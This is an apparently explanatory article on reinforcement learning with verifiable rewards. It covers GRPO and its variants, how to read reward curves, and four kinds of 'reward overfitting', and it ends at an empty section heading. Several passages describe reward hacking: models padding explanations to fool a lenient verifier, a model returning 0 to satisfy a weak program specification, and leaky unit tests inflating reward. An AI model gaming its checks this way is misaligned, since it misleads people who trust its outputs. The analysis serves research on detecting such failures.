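# Reward overfitting and low-rank weight updates in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

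## Training a language model on a reward that only says right or wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes an answer, the program accepts or rejects it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that accepted answers become more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, code and instructions with a checkable form. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) call it the dominant paradigm of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

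When a language model is trained with a reward based only on whether its answers are right or wrong, the reward on the training problems can keep rising while accuracy on new problems stays flat. This looks like overfitting, where a model fits the training problems in a way that does not carry over to others. The change in the weights also seems to lie in very few of the possible directions. According to a 2026 claim, these two observations are connected because the part of the change outside the leading direction raises the reward without improving performance on new problems. Judging that claim requires knowing how a right-or-wrong verdict changes the weights and what a rising reward curve measures.

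In February 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now the usual training algorithm, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), though the main run in that paper used rewards from a learned model, not a checking program. That November, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3* (2024), where they trained with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the combination of GRPO and rule-based rewards widely known in January 2025. It credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing the rule-based rewards for mathematics.

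### One training step

Each training step uses prompts such as competition problems. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of G responses, called rollouts. The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses, and it generates each response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per prompt, and *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 16, with 512 prompts per step.

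The verifier then extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with a stored one. Formulas are awkward to compare, so Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite their problems until every answer was an integer. One problem had the answer 11 − 2√6. The answer to the new version is k + m + n, where the original answer has the form k − m√n, so the verifier checks for 19. A rollout that reaches 19 through bad reasoning gets the same reward as one that reasons soundly, because the verifier checks only the final answer. That reward is usually 1, and a rejected rollout gets 0. Yu and colleagues used +1 and −1, but under GRPO this makes no difference, because the next operation removes the scale.

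That operation turns rewards into advantages. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 2 rollouts out of 8 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout has the advantage (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Other splits of the same eight give other values:

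| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success thus counts for a lot, and so does a rare failure.

In the final step, the update, every token of a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. A positive advantage makes the sampled tokens more probable in their context, and a negative one makes them less probable. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* that the size of the update for a sampled token of probability π is proportional to the advantage times (1 − π), so a token that the policy already produces 99 per cent of the time is barely affected. They also point out that although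 a solution may depend on a few decisions, routine tokens get the same credit as pivotal ones, and the correct steps of a failed solution get the same blame as the mistake.

For rewards of 0 and 1 the whole update has a simple form, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive exactly. Let s₊ be the average direction in weight space that makes the correct rollouts more probable, and s₋ the same for the wrong ones. With k correct rollouts out of G, the update from one prompt is

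$$g = \sigma\,(s_+ - s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

In the example the two correct rollouts contribute 2 × 1.73/8 = 0.433 and the six wrong ones 6 × 0.58/8 = 0.433 with the opposite sign, so the multiplier is 0.433, the standard deviation itself. (The derivation leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, which come below, and covers the first update after sampling.)

If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt gives no learning signal in that step. When the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance of this happening with G rollouts is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, that is about 10 per cent at p = 0.25 and 66 per cent at p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with solve rates measured for Llama-3.1-8B, and found that 44 per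 cent of prompts would give no signal with 8 rollouts and 17 per cent with 64. They describe 11.2 per cent as giving no signal at any group size. That figure is probably too high, since it counts every problem that Llama solved in none or all of 64 attempts, and a problem with a true solve rate of 1 per cent would often go unsolved in 64 attempts.

Supervised fine-tuning, an older method, needs no sampling. It raises the probability of each token in a reference answer, given the tokens before it, so every token has a target. RLVR has a target only for the final answer, and it reinforces text that the policy generates. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also trains on the policy's own responses, but its reward comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict what people prefer. The reward model is reliable mainly on responses like those in its training data,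 and the policy moves away from them as it trains. A verifier applies the same rule however far the policy moves, although verifiers also make errors.

### The GRPO objective and its variants

GRPO does not apply the advantages directly. It gives token t of rollout i the score

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

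It then averages the scores within each rollout, whose length in tokens is n_i, averages the results across the group, and maximises the expected value:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1+\dots+L_G}{G}\right], \qquad L_i = \frac{L_{i,1}+\dots+L_{i,n_i}}{n_i}$$

The ratio ρ is the probability the current policy gives token t of rollout i, divided by the probability the policy gave that token when it sampled the rollout. It starts at 1 and moves away from that value if the algorithm makes several updates from one batch of rollouts.

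The clip limits that drift by setting ρ̄ to ρ when ρ is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and to the nearer bound when it is outside that range. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops growing once a token is 1.2 times as probable as before if the advantage is positive, or 0.8 times as probable if it is negative. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, so ρ was still 1 and the clip never acted. Yu and colleagues made 16 updates per batch, so the clip mattered. They note that the upper limit restricts improbable tokens more than probable ones. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

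The second term penalises distance from a frozen reference policy, usually the starting model. This distance is the KL divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over responses sampled from the trained policy, where p is a response's probability under the trained policy and q is its probability under the reference. It is 0 when the policies are identical, and at 1 nat the trained policy's responses are typically about 2.7 times as probable under it as under the reference. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence token by token as u − log u − 1, where u is the token's reference probability divided by its current one, and weights it with β = 0.04. In the 70-billion-parameter run of Lambert and colleagues, the KL divergence stayed well below 1 throughout.

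Two variants from March 2025 change parts of this formula. Yu and colleagues introduced DAPO, and Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

| | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the standard deviation | yes | no | yes |
| Treatment of length | average within each rollout, then across rollouts | division by a constant | average over all tokens of the group |
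| Clip range for ρ | 1 − ε to 1 + ε | 1 − ε to 1 + ε | 0.8 to 1.28 |
| KL term | yes | no | no |
| Groups all right or all wrong | stay in the batch, no signal | stay in the batch, no signal | make way for other prompts |

Liu and colleagues object to both divisions in GRPO. Dividing by length gives each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer a tenth of the penalty given to each token of a 100-token one, so the policy drifts towards long wrong answers. In their experiments, Dr. GRPO shortened wrong answers substantially. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves. By Bay and Yearick's identity, the multiplier is σ with this division and σ² without it, so a question with one success in eight gets 66 per cent of the weight of an evenly split one with the division, and 44 per cent without it.

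The effect of these changes on accuracy is less clear. Yu and colleagues raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 30 per cent with plain GRPO to 50 per cent with all their changes, which included a softer treatment of overlong answers. The largest gain, from 42 to 50 per cent, came from replacing groups without signal. But they added the changes one after another, so the share of each may depend on the order. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a small test of the normalisation alone, using a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO scored 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, compared with 0.526 for the standard version. The average gain of about 0.01 is smaller than the difference of 0.015 between the two runs.

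Both variants drop the KL term. Liu and colleagues argue that its purpose in RLHF was to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary with a rule-based verifier. Yu and colleagues add that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Even with accurate verdicts, though, a KL penalty limits how much a policy adapts to its particular training prompts. Without it, nothing in the objective pulls the policy back towards the starting model.

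### What a reward curve measures

The training reward at a given step is the mean reward of the rollouts sampled at that step. Held-out accuracy is the same kind of average on problems that were never used in an update. Test sets are often small, so evaluators sample each problem repeatedly. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) average over 16 responses per problem in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, and Yu and colleagues average over 32.

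A third measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. It separates policies that average accuracy cannot tell apart. Take two problems. One policy solves each of them half the time; another always solves the first and never the second. Both have an accuracy of 0.5, but pass@8 is 0.996 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second. If c of n sampled responses are correct, one can estimate pass@k as the share of all possible sets of k responses that contain a correct one, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k out of n. For 2 correct rollouts in 8, pass@4 comes to 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote among K responses but left pass@K where it was, which suggests that the model had become more consistent on problems already within its reach. (That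 run used the learned reward model.)

On the first pass through the data, the mean training reward measures the policy's accuracy on unseen problems from the training distribution. The policy samples its rollouts and the verifier scores them before the weights change, so each new prompt is scored before any update has used it. If a run never repeats a prompt, its whole reward curve is a noisy held-out curve. It may still differ from a benchmark score because benchmark problems come from other sources and because filters change the mix of training problems. Rahman and colleagues, for instance, train only on problems that the starting model solves between 1 and 15 times out of 16.

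The second time a prompt is used in training, the weights already contain an update that favoured the accepted rollouts for that prompt, including the tokens that state its answer. A higher reward may therefore reflect better reasoning or a higher probability of writing the answer, "19", when this problem appears, and the verifier cannot distinguish the two. The second explanation becomes more plausible the more often the prompt is repeated.

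Training runs often repeat problems. Lambert and colleagues went through the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K about 13 times in their trial runs. They chose the final checkpoints (saved states of the model) by accuracy on development benchmarks, not by reward. The dataset of Yu and colleagues has about 17,000 prompts, so a run that uses 512 per step starts repeating prompts after about 33 steps, or sooner if it discards groups without signal. Rahman and colleagues deliberately used extreme repetition. Their smallest setting repeats 8 prompts eight times each to fill a batch of 64, so from the second step onwards the training reward comes only from problems the model has already trained on.

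Yu and colleagues report that the final training reward often has little correlation with validation accuracy, which they interpret as overfitting. Repeated prompts would produce this pattern, but a validation set that differs from the training problems in kind or difficulty would also produce it, even if the policy had memorised nothing. Testing the policy on held-out problems from the same source as the training prompts, under the same sampling settings, would distinguish between the two explanations.

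## Four things that overfitting the reward can mean

When training reward rises but accuracy elsewhere does not, a run may have one or more of four conditions: prompt overfitting, verifier exploitation, narrowing and implicit reward overfitting. Papers call more than one of these overfitting, but each can occur without the other three and needs its own measurement.

### Definitions and measurements

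In prompt overfitting, the policy's reward keeps rising on prompts it has already trained on, while its held-out accuracy does not rise. Researchers can detect this by setting aside a random sample of the training problems before the run, then later sampling the policy on both the held-out and the trained problems with the same verifier and settings. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, came close to this design by testing on 500 problems from the training distribution. With the total amount of training fixed, they saw no significant drop in performance from using each problem up to 25 times, but clear overfitting at 100.

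A policy with separate parameters for every prompt could have only this condition. Its reward on the training prompts could climb to 1 while its answers to all other problems stayed the same. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) built such a policy in *Wrong the Same Way* as a control for experiments with a tiny multiplication model. Language models share their weights between prompts, so fitting one prompt usually changes the answers to others.

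Verifier exploitation is a shift, during training, from correct answers towards wrong ones that the verifier accepts. Li and colleagues measure it by the hack fraction, the probability that a rewarded response is wrong, averaged over the N prompts:

$$h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{P(\text{accepted and wrong}\mid x)}{P(\text{accepted}\mid x)}$$

Dividing before averaging keeps the hack fraction from changing when only the acceptance rates change. Suppose the verifier accepts half of the responses to one prompt, and a tenth of those accepted are wrong. On another prompt it accepts a tenth of the responses, and half of those accepted are wrong. The hack fraction is (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3, whereas pooling all accepted responses gives 0.1/0.6 = 0.17. If training then raises the acceptance rate to 100 per cent on both prompts without changing the share of accepted responses that are wrong on each, the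 hack fraction stays at 0.3. The pooled figure rises to 0.3, although the policy has not moved towards wrong answers on either prompt.

In theory it should always stay there. The policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model gives response y the probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Every accepted response has its probability multiplied by the same factor, so the proportions among accepted responses stay as they were in the starting model. The verifier's errors still inflate the reward, but the policy's wrong answers come from the starting model, not from training. (Actual training takes small steps on shared weights, and Li and colleagues found that the hack fraction then drifts, sometimes up and sometimes down.) An inflated reward therefore does not establish exploitation. *Checking the Checkers*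 (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, lists one in which leaky unit tests added 8.37 points to training reward without affecting held-out accuracy. On a graph, this gap between reward and accuracy would look like prompt overfitting, but lenient tests alone can produce it.

Exploitation can occur without prompt overfitting when the verifier rewards the same trick on unseen problems. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain the decisions of access-control rules. Their verifier ignored superfluous reasons, and the model learned to pad its explanations. On rules not seen in training, the verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

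Narrowing is a change in how successes are spread over problems. On a fixed held-out set, pass@1 holds or rises while pass@k falls for some large k. For example, a policy might solve each of ten problems 20 per cent of the time. After training on fresh prompts with a perfect verifier, it might always solve six of them and never solve the other four. Pass@1 would triple from 0.2 to 0.6, but pass@64 would fall from almost 1 to 0.6.

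Whether a model appears to have narrowed depends on the k in pass@k and on the test set, so a claim that it has narrowed is incomplete without both. *RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a run in which average accuracy on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, rose from 8.0 to 19.8 per cent. Pass@8 rose slightly, from 26.4 to 27.7 per cent, but pass@32 fell from 36.2 to 30.0 per cent. On AIME, the same method raised pass@32 from 46.7 to 63.3 per cent.

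When k is very large, pass@k is insensitive to most of what training does. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem solved one time in eight has a pass@256 indistinguishable from 1. Pass@256 changes only when success rates are around 1 per cent or lower, and at those rates lucky guesses count too. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random would give a pass@256 of about 0.23. Pass@k also shows only the net change across a set of problems, because gains on some offset losses on others. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports both for olympiad problems. Between steps 30 and 300, the number newly solved fell from 13 to 5, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61.

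Implicit reward overfitting occurs when one part of the weight update provides the whole gain in held-out accuracy, and adding the rest raises only the training reward. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. Suppose a model starts at 40 per cent on both training and held-out problems. Part A of its update alone raises both scores to 60 per cent. The full update, A plus B, raises the training score to 75 per cent but leaves the held-out score at 60. This is not prompt overfitting, because held-out accuracy has risen over the run, and it can occur even with a faultless verifier.

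To find such a part, you have to remove B from the weights or suppress it during training, then sample again. Ye and colleagues suppressed everything except the strongest direction of the update, which lowered training reward but barely changed test accuracy. The result also depends on the sampling settings. If B only makes responses more consistent, it can raise the mean reward of sampled rollouts without improving the score on a test that always takes the most probable token. In the example, comparing training and held-out problems would show a gap of 15 points, but not which part of the update caused it.

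| Condition | What to measure | Sign of the condition | Case without the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt overfitting | Reward on used and reserved prompts from one source | Rises on used prompts only | Separate parameters for each prompt |
| Verifier exploitation | True correctness of accepted answers, prompt by prompt | Accepted wrong answers gain on correct ones | A trick that also works on unseen prompts |
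| Narrowing | Pass@1 and pass@k from many samples per held-out problem | Pass@1 holds or rises, pass@k falls | Six of ten problems become certain, four impossible |
| Implicit reward overfitting | Both accuracies with and without part of the update | The part raises training reward only | Held-out accuracy rises, all of it through another part |

### Hard cases

If a run never repeats a prompt, every reward is measured on a prompt the model has not yet trained on, so the reward curve cannot show prompt overfitting. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a run of roughly one pass through the data in which mean reward rose from 0.295 to 0.446 and validation pass@1 rose from 45.8 to 54.3 per cent. Training on a prompt once might still have some effect specific to that prompt, but this would show only if the used prompts were sampled again. Exploitation and narrowing can occur without repeated prompts.

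Implicit reward overfitting, by contrast, can hardly occur unless training reuses prompts. When every prompt is new, any part of the update that raises the recorded reward also raises accuracy on new problems from the same source. That part could fail to help on a test set only if the test uses a different source, verifier or sampling settings from training.

At the other extreme, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a model on a single algebra problem. The reward was close to the maximum before step 100, yet average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. A policy can apparently fit its only prompt completely without prompt overfitting, which requires held-out accuracy to stop rising. After about 1,400 steps, the model's responses to the training problem mixed the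 correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting, but it fits none of the four definitions, because the reward and the test results both stayed high.

The stored answer to that problem, 12.8, was also slightly wrong; the true value is about 12.70. Before training, the model wrote 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8 per cent of samples and 12.8 in 6.3 per cent. If the checker accepts only 12.8, the policy must replace its most common answer, 12.7, with a less accurate one to get full reward.

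Deliberately false labels make this the general case. When the verifier rejects the correct answer to a prompt, every accepted answer is wrong, so the hack fraction stays at 1 however the policy changes. Li and colleagues also track the log ratio of the probability of the accepted wrong answers to that of the correct one. This ratio rises as the policy fits the label, so by this measure fitting a false label counts as exploitation.

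Whether this is also prompt overfitting depends on how predictable the labels are. If the false answers are random, the policy has to memorise each one and gains nothing on new problems. Rahman and colleagues instead used the model's own most frequent wrong answers. A policy can fit those by making its usual mistakes more often, and it may then make them more often on new problems too. Scoring the policy on held-out problems against both the true answers and false answers chosen by the same method would show whether it had only memorised the labels or had become more prone to its usual mistakes.

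Some false labels have no effect. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a false label inactive if the policy gives it probability zero, and active otherwise. A language model gives almost any answer some probability, so in practice whether a false label has an effect depends on the number of rollouts. An answer with a probability of 0.063, such as the answer 12.8 above, appears at least once in eight rollouts about 41 per cent of the time. If it doesn't appear, every reward is 0 and the prompt gives no signal.

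The true answer key has to be reliable too. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked a set of supposedly incorrect labels and found that at least 16 per cent were correct. After they removed these, a model trained on the remaining false labels did better than its starting point at k = 1 but worse at larger k. A model can therefore narrow while fitting false labels.

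Held-out accuracy is unreliable if the benchmark is contaminated, meaning that the model saw some of its problems in pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, a popular test set. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with none on a newer benchmark. A rise in accuracy on MATH-500 may therefore come from recall, and could hide prompt overfitting.

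In one experiment, Wu and colleagues assigned each reward by coin toss. The expected reward stayed at 0.5 whatever the policy did, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably. They attribute the rise to recall and to adaptation to the prompt format. This is the reverse of overfitting, because test accuracy improved without any increase in expected reward. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports similar gains from incorrect rewards in Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo models. Testing on problems written or generated after the model's release keeps recall from inflating accuracy.

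### How papers use the words

Zeng and colleagues define "RL overfitting" as a rise in training reward while accuracy and pass@32 on AIME 2024 stagnate or fall. This definition combines prompt overfitting with a loss of solvable problems. The AIME problems are not a random sample of the training set, so differences between the two sources could also contribute to the gap. Chen and colleagues use "overtraining" to mean continuing to update on a problem after updates can no longer improve a chosen metric. The late stage of their run looks like prompt overfitting if the metric is pass@1 and amounts to narrowing if it is pass@256.

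Rahman and colleagues say that a model "memorises" when its reward saturates quickly with little gain elsewhere. Their Llama models did this while giving more varied responses than the Qwen models, so a model can memorise without losing variety. Many of the correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them. Gupta and Joshi note that if the true standard includes valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a verifier error. By that standard, those memorised answers would also be a form of verifier exploitation.

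"Reward hacking" usually refers to verifier exploitation, but papers differ on when the term applies. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) applies it to models that exploit flaws in verification for higher reward without improving on the intended task. Arunkumar and colleagues require the true objective to fall, which is over-optimisation. Exploitation can begin earlier, while true accuracy is still rising. For example, if correct answers rise from 30 to 60 per cent of responses to a prompt and accepted wrong answers rise from 3 to 30 per cent, accuracy doubles, but the hack fraction (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) rises from 9 to 33 per cent.

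Ye and colleagues also use implicit reward overfitting to explain why pass@k can fall below the starting model's at large k, which would make narrowing a consequence of this overfitting. But their experiment compares mean reward and test accuracy, and neither measures how successes are spread over problems.

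## Training reward that rises after held-out performance has stopped

### Where held-out accuracy stops

Chen and colleagues observed prompt overfitting in an otherwise ordinary training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on the MATH training set of about 7,500 competition problems. Each step used 1,024 problems with 8 rollouts each, so one pass through the data took about seven steps. They trained for 20 passes without a KL penalty. Success on the training problems and accuracy on MATH-500 rose together for the first five passes. After that, training success climbed from 68.69 to 77.06 per cent, while MATH-500 accuracy levelled off at about 72 per cent.

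MATH-500 is a sample of test problems from the same collection as the training problems, so a difference in source can hardly explain the divergence. Sampling settings might explain part of it. Chen and colleagues ran their benchmark tests at a temperature of 0.6, which favours a model's most probable tokens. If the training rollouts used a higher temperature, a policy that merely became more consistent would gain more in training reward than in test accuracy.

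Accuracy can keep rising after the fifth pass. Chen and colleagues also ran W-RF, a variant that gives correct rollouts less weight than wrong ones. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, its accuracy rose from 74.0 to 76.5 per cent on MATH-500 and from 36.3 to 38.5 per cent on OlympiadBench.

A similar divergence appears outside mathematics. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools try to prove that a program meets its specification. A proved program earned a reward of 1, and one that only compiled earned 0.1. On 265 validation problems from the same source as the training set, the mean reward rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430, when the training reward was 0.595. By step 500, the training reward had risen to 0.752, but the validation reward had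 fallen to 0.539.

The fall in validation reward is uncertain. Tan sampled one response per validation problem, which gives each figure a standard error of about 0.03, and 0.581 was the highest of about a hundred measurements, so chance probably inflated it. There is stronger evidence that training reward rose by 0.157 with no gain on the validation problems. In both training and validation, the model also earned some reward without solving the intended problem. For example, one specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model satisfied it by returning 0.

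After filtering out weak specifications, Tan trained again on harder tasks. Held-out reward fell from 0.247 at step 120 to 0.097 at step 150, and training reward fell from 0.197 to 0.090. The policy had become worse even on the problems it was training on, which would have been mistaken for severe overfitting if only held-out reward had been measured.

In a third run, Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on 1,209 problems, using 128 per step. Test accuracy did not improve significantly after step 1,000, but training accuracy had not levelled off after 2,000 steps.

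| Run | Training data | Passes when held-out performance stopped rising | Training reward after that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | About 7,500 mathematics problems | 5 | 68.7 to 77.1 per cent |
| Tan | Dafny programming tasks | 11 | 0.595 to 0.752 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,209 mathematics problems | About 106 | Not yet level at step 2,000 |

The number of repetitions before test accuracy levels off varies too much between runs for any fixed number to mark the start of overfitting. The third run fits the finding of Tan, Geng and colleagues that overfitting is clear by 100 uses of each problem, but the first levelled off far earlier. The number of updates also varies widely, from about 280 in the first run to about 8,000 in the third. Held-out accuracy may stop rising simply because the model has learned what it can from that training set, whether or not it has begun to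 memorise problems. Any further rise in reward then has to come from improvement on the training problems alone.

### What the later passes cost

In the run by Chen and colleagues, later passes over the training data also reduced the share of problems the model could solve when given many attempts. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent, while pass@1 went from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent. These figures are averages over OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, a set of undergraduate problems in mathematics and science.

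Their explanation starts from how little most updates can add to pass@k. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a small increase in p raises this at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\text{pass@}k}{dp} = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

Pass@256 increases with p, the probability of solving a problem in one attempt, at a rate of 256 when p is 0 but only about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. By this metric, any further update on a problem solved once in eight attempts is therefore overtraining.

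This explains why pass@256 does not rise, but not why it falls. They attribute the fall to sampling. Solutions that are already probable appear in more rollouts and receive more reinforcement, so the policy concentrates on them and rarer solutions become less probable. The training set did not include these benchmark problems, so this concentration must extend to them through the shared weights.

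To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues trained separate models, each updated only on problems with a fixed number of correct rollouts out of 8 (0, 1, 4 or 8). Training only on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more correct rollouts tended to lower it, and the drop tended to grow with the number of correct rollouts. Under GRPO, a group with no correct rollouts gives no training signal, but this experiment used rewards of +1 and −1 without normalising them within the group. Training therefore made every sampled wrong answer less probable and left more probability for answers the policy had not yet tried.

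The proposed fix, Bayesian Boundary Gating, builds on this result. It estimates p from the number of successes in eight rollouts, treating all values as equally likely beforehand, and weights each problem by the expected value of k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k set to 16, problems with no successes get 67 per cent of the weight. Those with one, two and three successes get 23, 7 and 2 per cent, and the method skips problems with more than three. It also reduces the weight of correct rollouts to 0.3, as W-RF does.

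| | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The method keeps most of the gain in pass@1 and avoids the loss at large k. The large difference on AIME 2025 is only five problems out of 30, and each figure comes from a single training run. Small differences are weak evidence, because the paper's two tables give 75.5 and 76.5 per cent for the same W-RF setting on MATH-500. Stopping W-RF after five passes is simpler, but on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench gating scored 0.8 to 1.6 points higher at pass@1 and about a point or less higher at pass@256. On these figures, plain GRPO remains the better choice if users will sample only one answer.

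### Does training add solvable problems?

The fall in pass@k is central to a dispute about what RLVR can teach. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues argued that RLVR makes existing solutions more probable without adding reasoning capacity. Their evidence was that starting models overtake their trained versions when k is large. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reported contrary evidence from a much longer run on more varied tasks, after which the model solved problems that the starting model had failed regardless of the number of attempts.

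Chen and colleagues object to the inference itself, because a net fall can hide gains. They sampled 256 responses to each of 976 held-out problems before and after training. The starting model solved 711 of the problems at least once and never solved the other 265. After 20 passes, the trained model solved 38 of the 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711.

Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model with a success rate of 1 in 300 can solve a problem in one set of 256 attempts and miss it in the next. Chen and colleagues calculated that if an unchanged model has five successes across the two sets, all five will fall in the second about 3 per cent of the time. Only 3 of the 38 newly solved problems had at least five correct responses after training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five before it. The losses are therefore better established than the gains, although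 the paper emphasises the gains.

Early in training, the set of problems the model can solve may not shrink. When Rahman and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on eight problems, average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 7.3 points before the reward levelled off, and pass@16 rose by 16.7 points. Pass@16 is a poor measure of rare solutions, but it would not rise this much if the model were only becoming more consistent. These results are compatible with the later decline that Chen and colleagues found. Long training on a narrow set of problems makes the model lose more solvable problems than it gains, but a net loss does not establish that the model has learned nothing new.

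### How quickly the reward saturates

Some models reach nearly full reward after a few dozen steps, and others take hundreds. Rahman and colleagues argue that this speed predicts whether a model will generalise. They define the saturation step as the first step at which the mean training reward reaches 99 per cent of its maximum over the run:

$$t_{\text{sat}} = \min\{\,t : \bar r_t \ge 0.99\,\max_s \bar r_s\,\}$$

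The search leaves out the last 50 of the 496 steps. Because the threshold depends on the run's own maximum, a run can saturate well below full reward. With eight training problems in mathematics, the results were as follows:

| Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 by then, in points | Largest further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
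| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |

Two of these entries are doubtful. An appendix gives 42.6 instead of 32.1 for the second model. The largest further gain cannot be negative under the paper's definition, so Llama's −1.9 presumably means that its score fell.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama memorises the eight problems while the Qwen models learn to reason. The gains at saturation are weak evidence for this. Llama saturated after 55 updates and Qwen2.5-Math after 302, so Llama had gained about twice as much per update. Training on only eight problems had not hurt Llama by then, since a Llama model training on 2,048 problems scored 0.9 points lower at step 55 on average across the mathematics benchmarks. The general Qwen model also saturated earlier than the mathematical one but gained more on MATH-500, though less on two other benchmarks.

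The later part of the runs supports the conclusion better. After saturation, Llama's scores stagnated or fell when it was trained on eight problems, and it needed at least 512 for substantial gains. The number of training problems made almost no difference to the Qwen models' mathematics scores. But it did affect Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on puzzles such as finding the largest island in a grid, which were less common in its pretraining. This suggests, as Rahman and colleagues believe, that the difference depends on how much a model already knows about a field, not on the model family.

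### Fitting false answers

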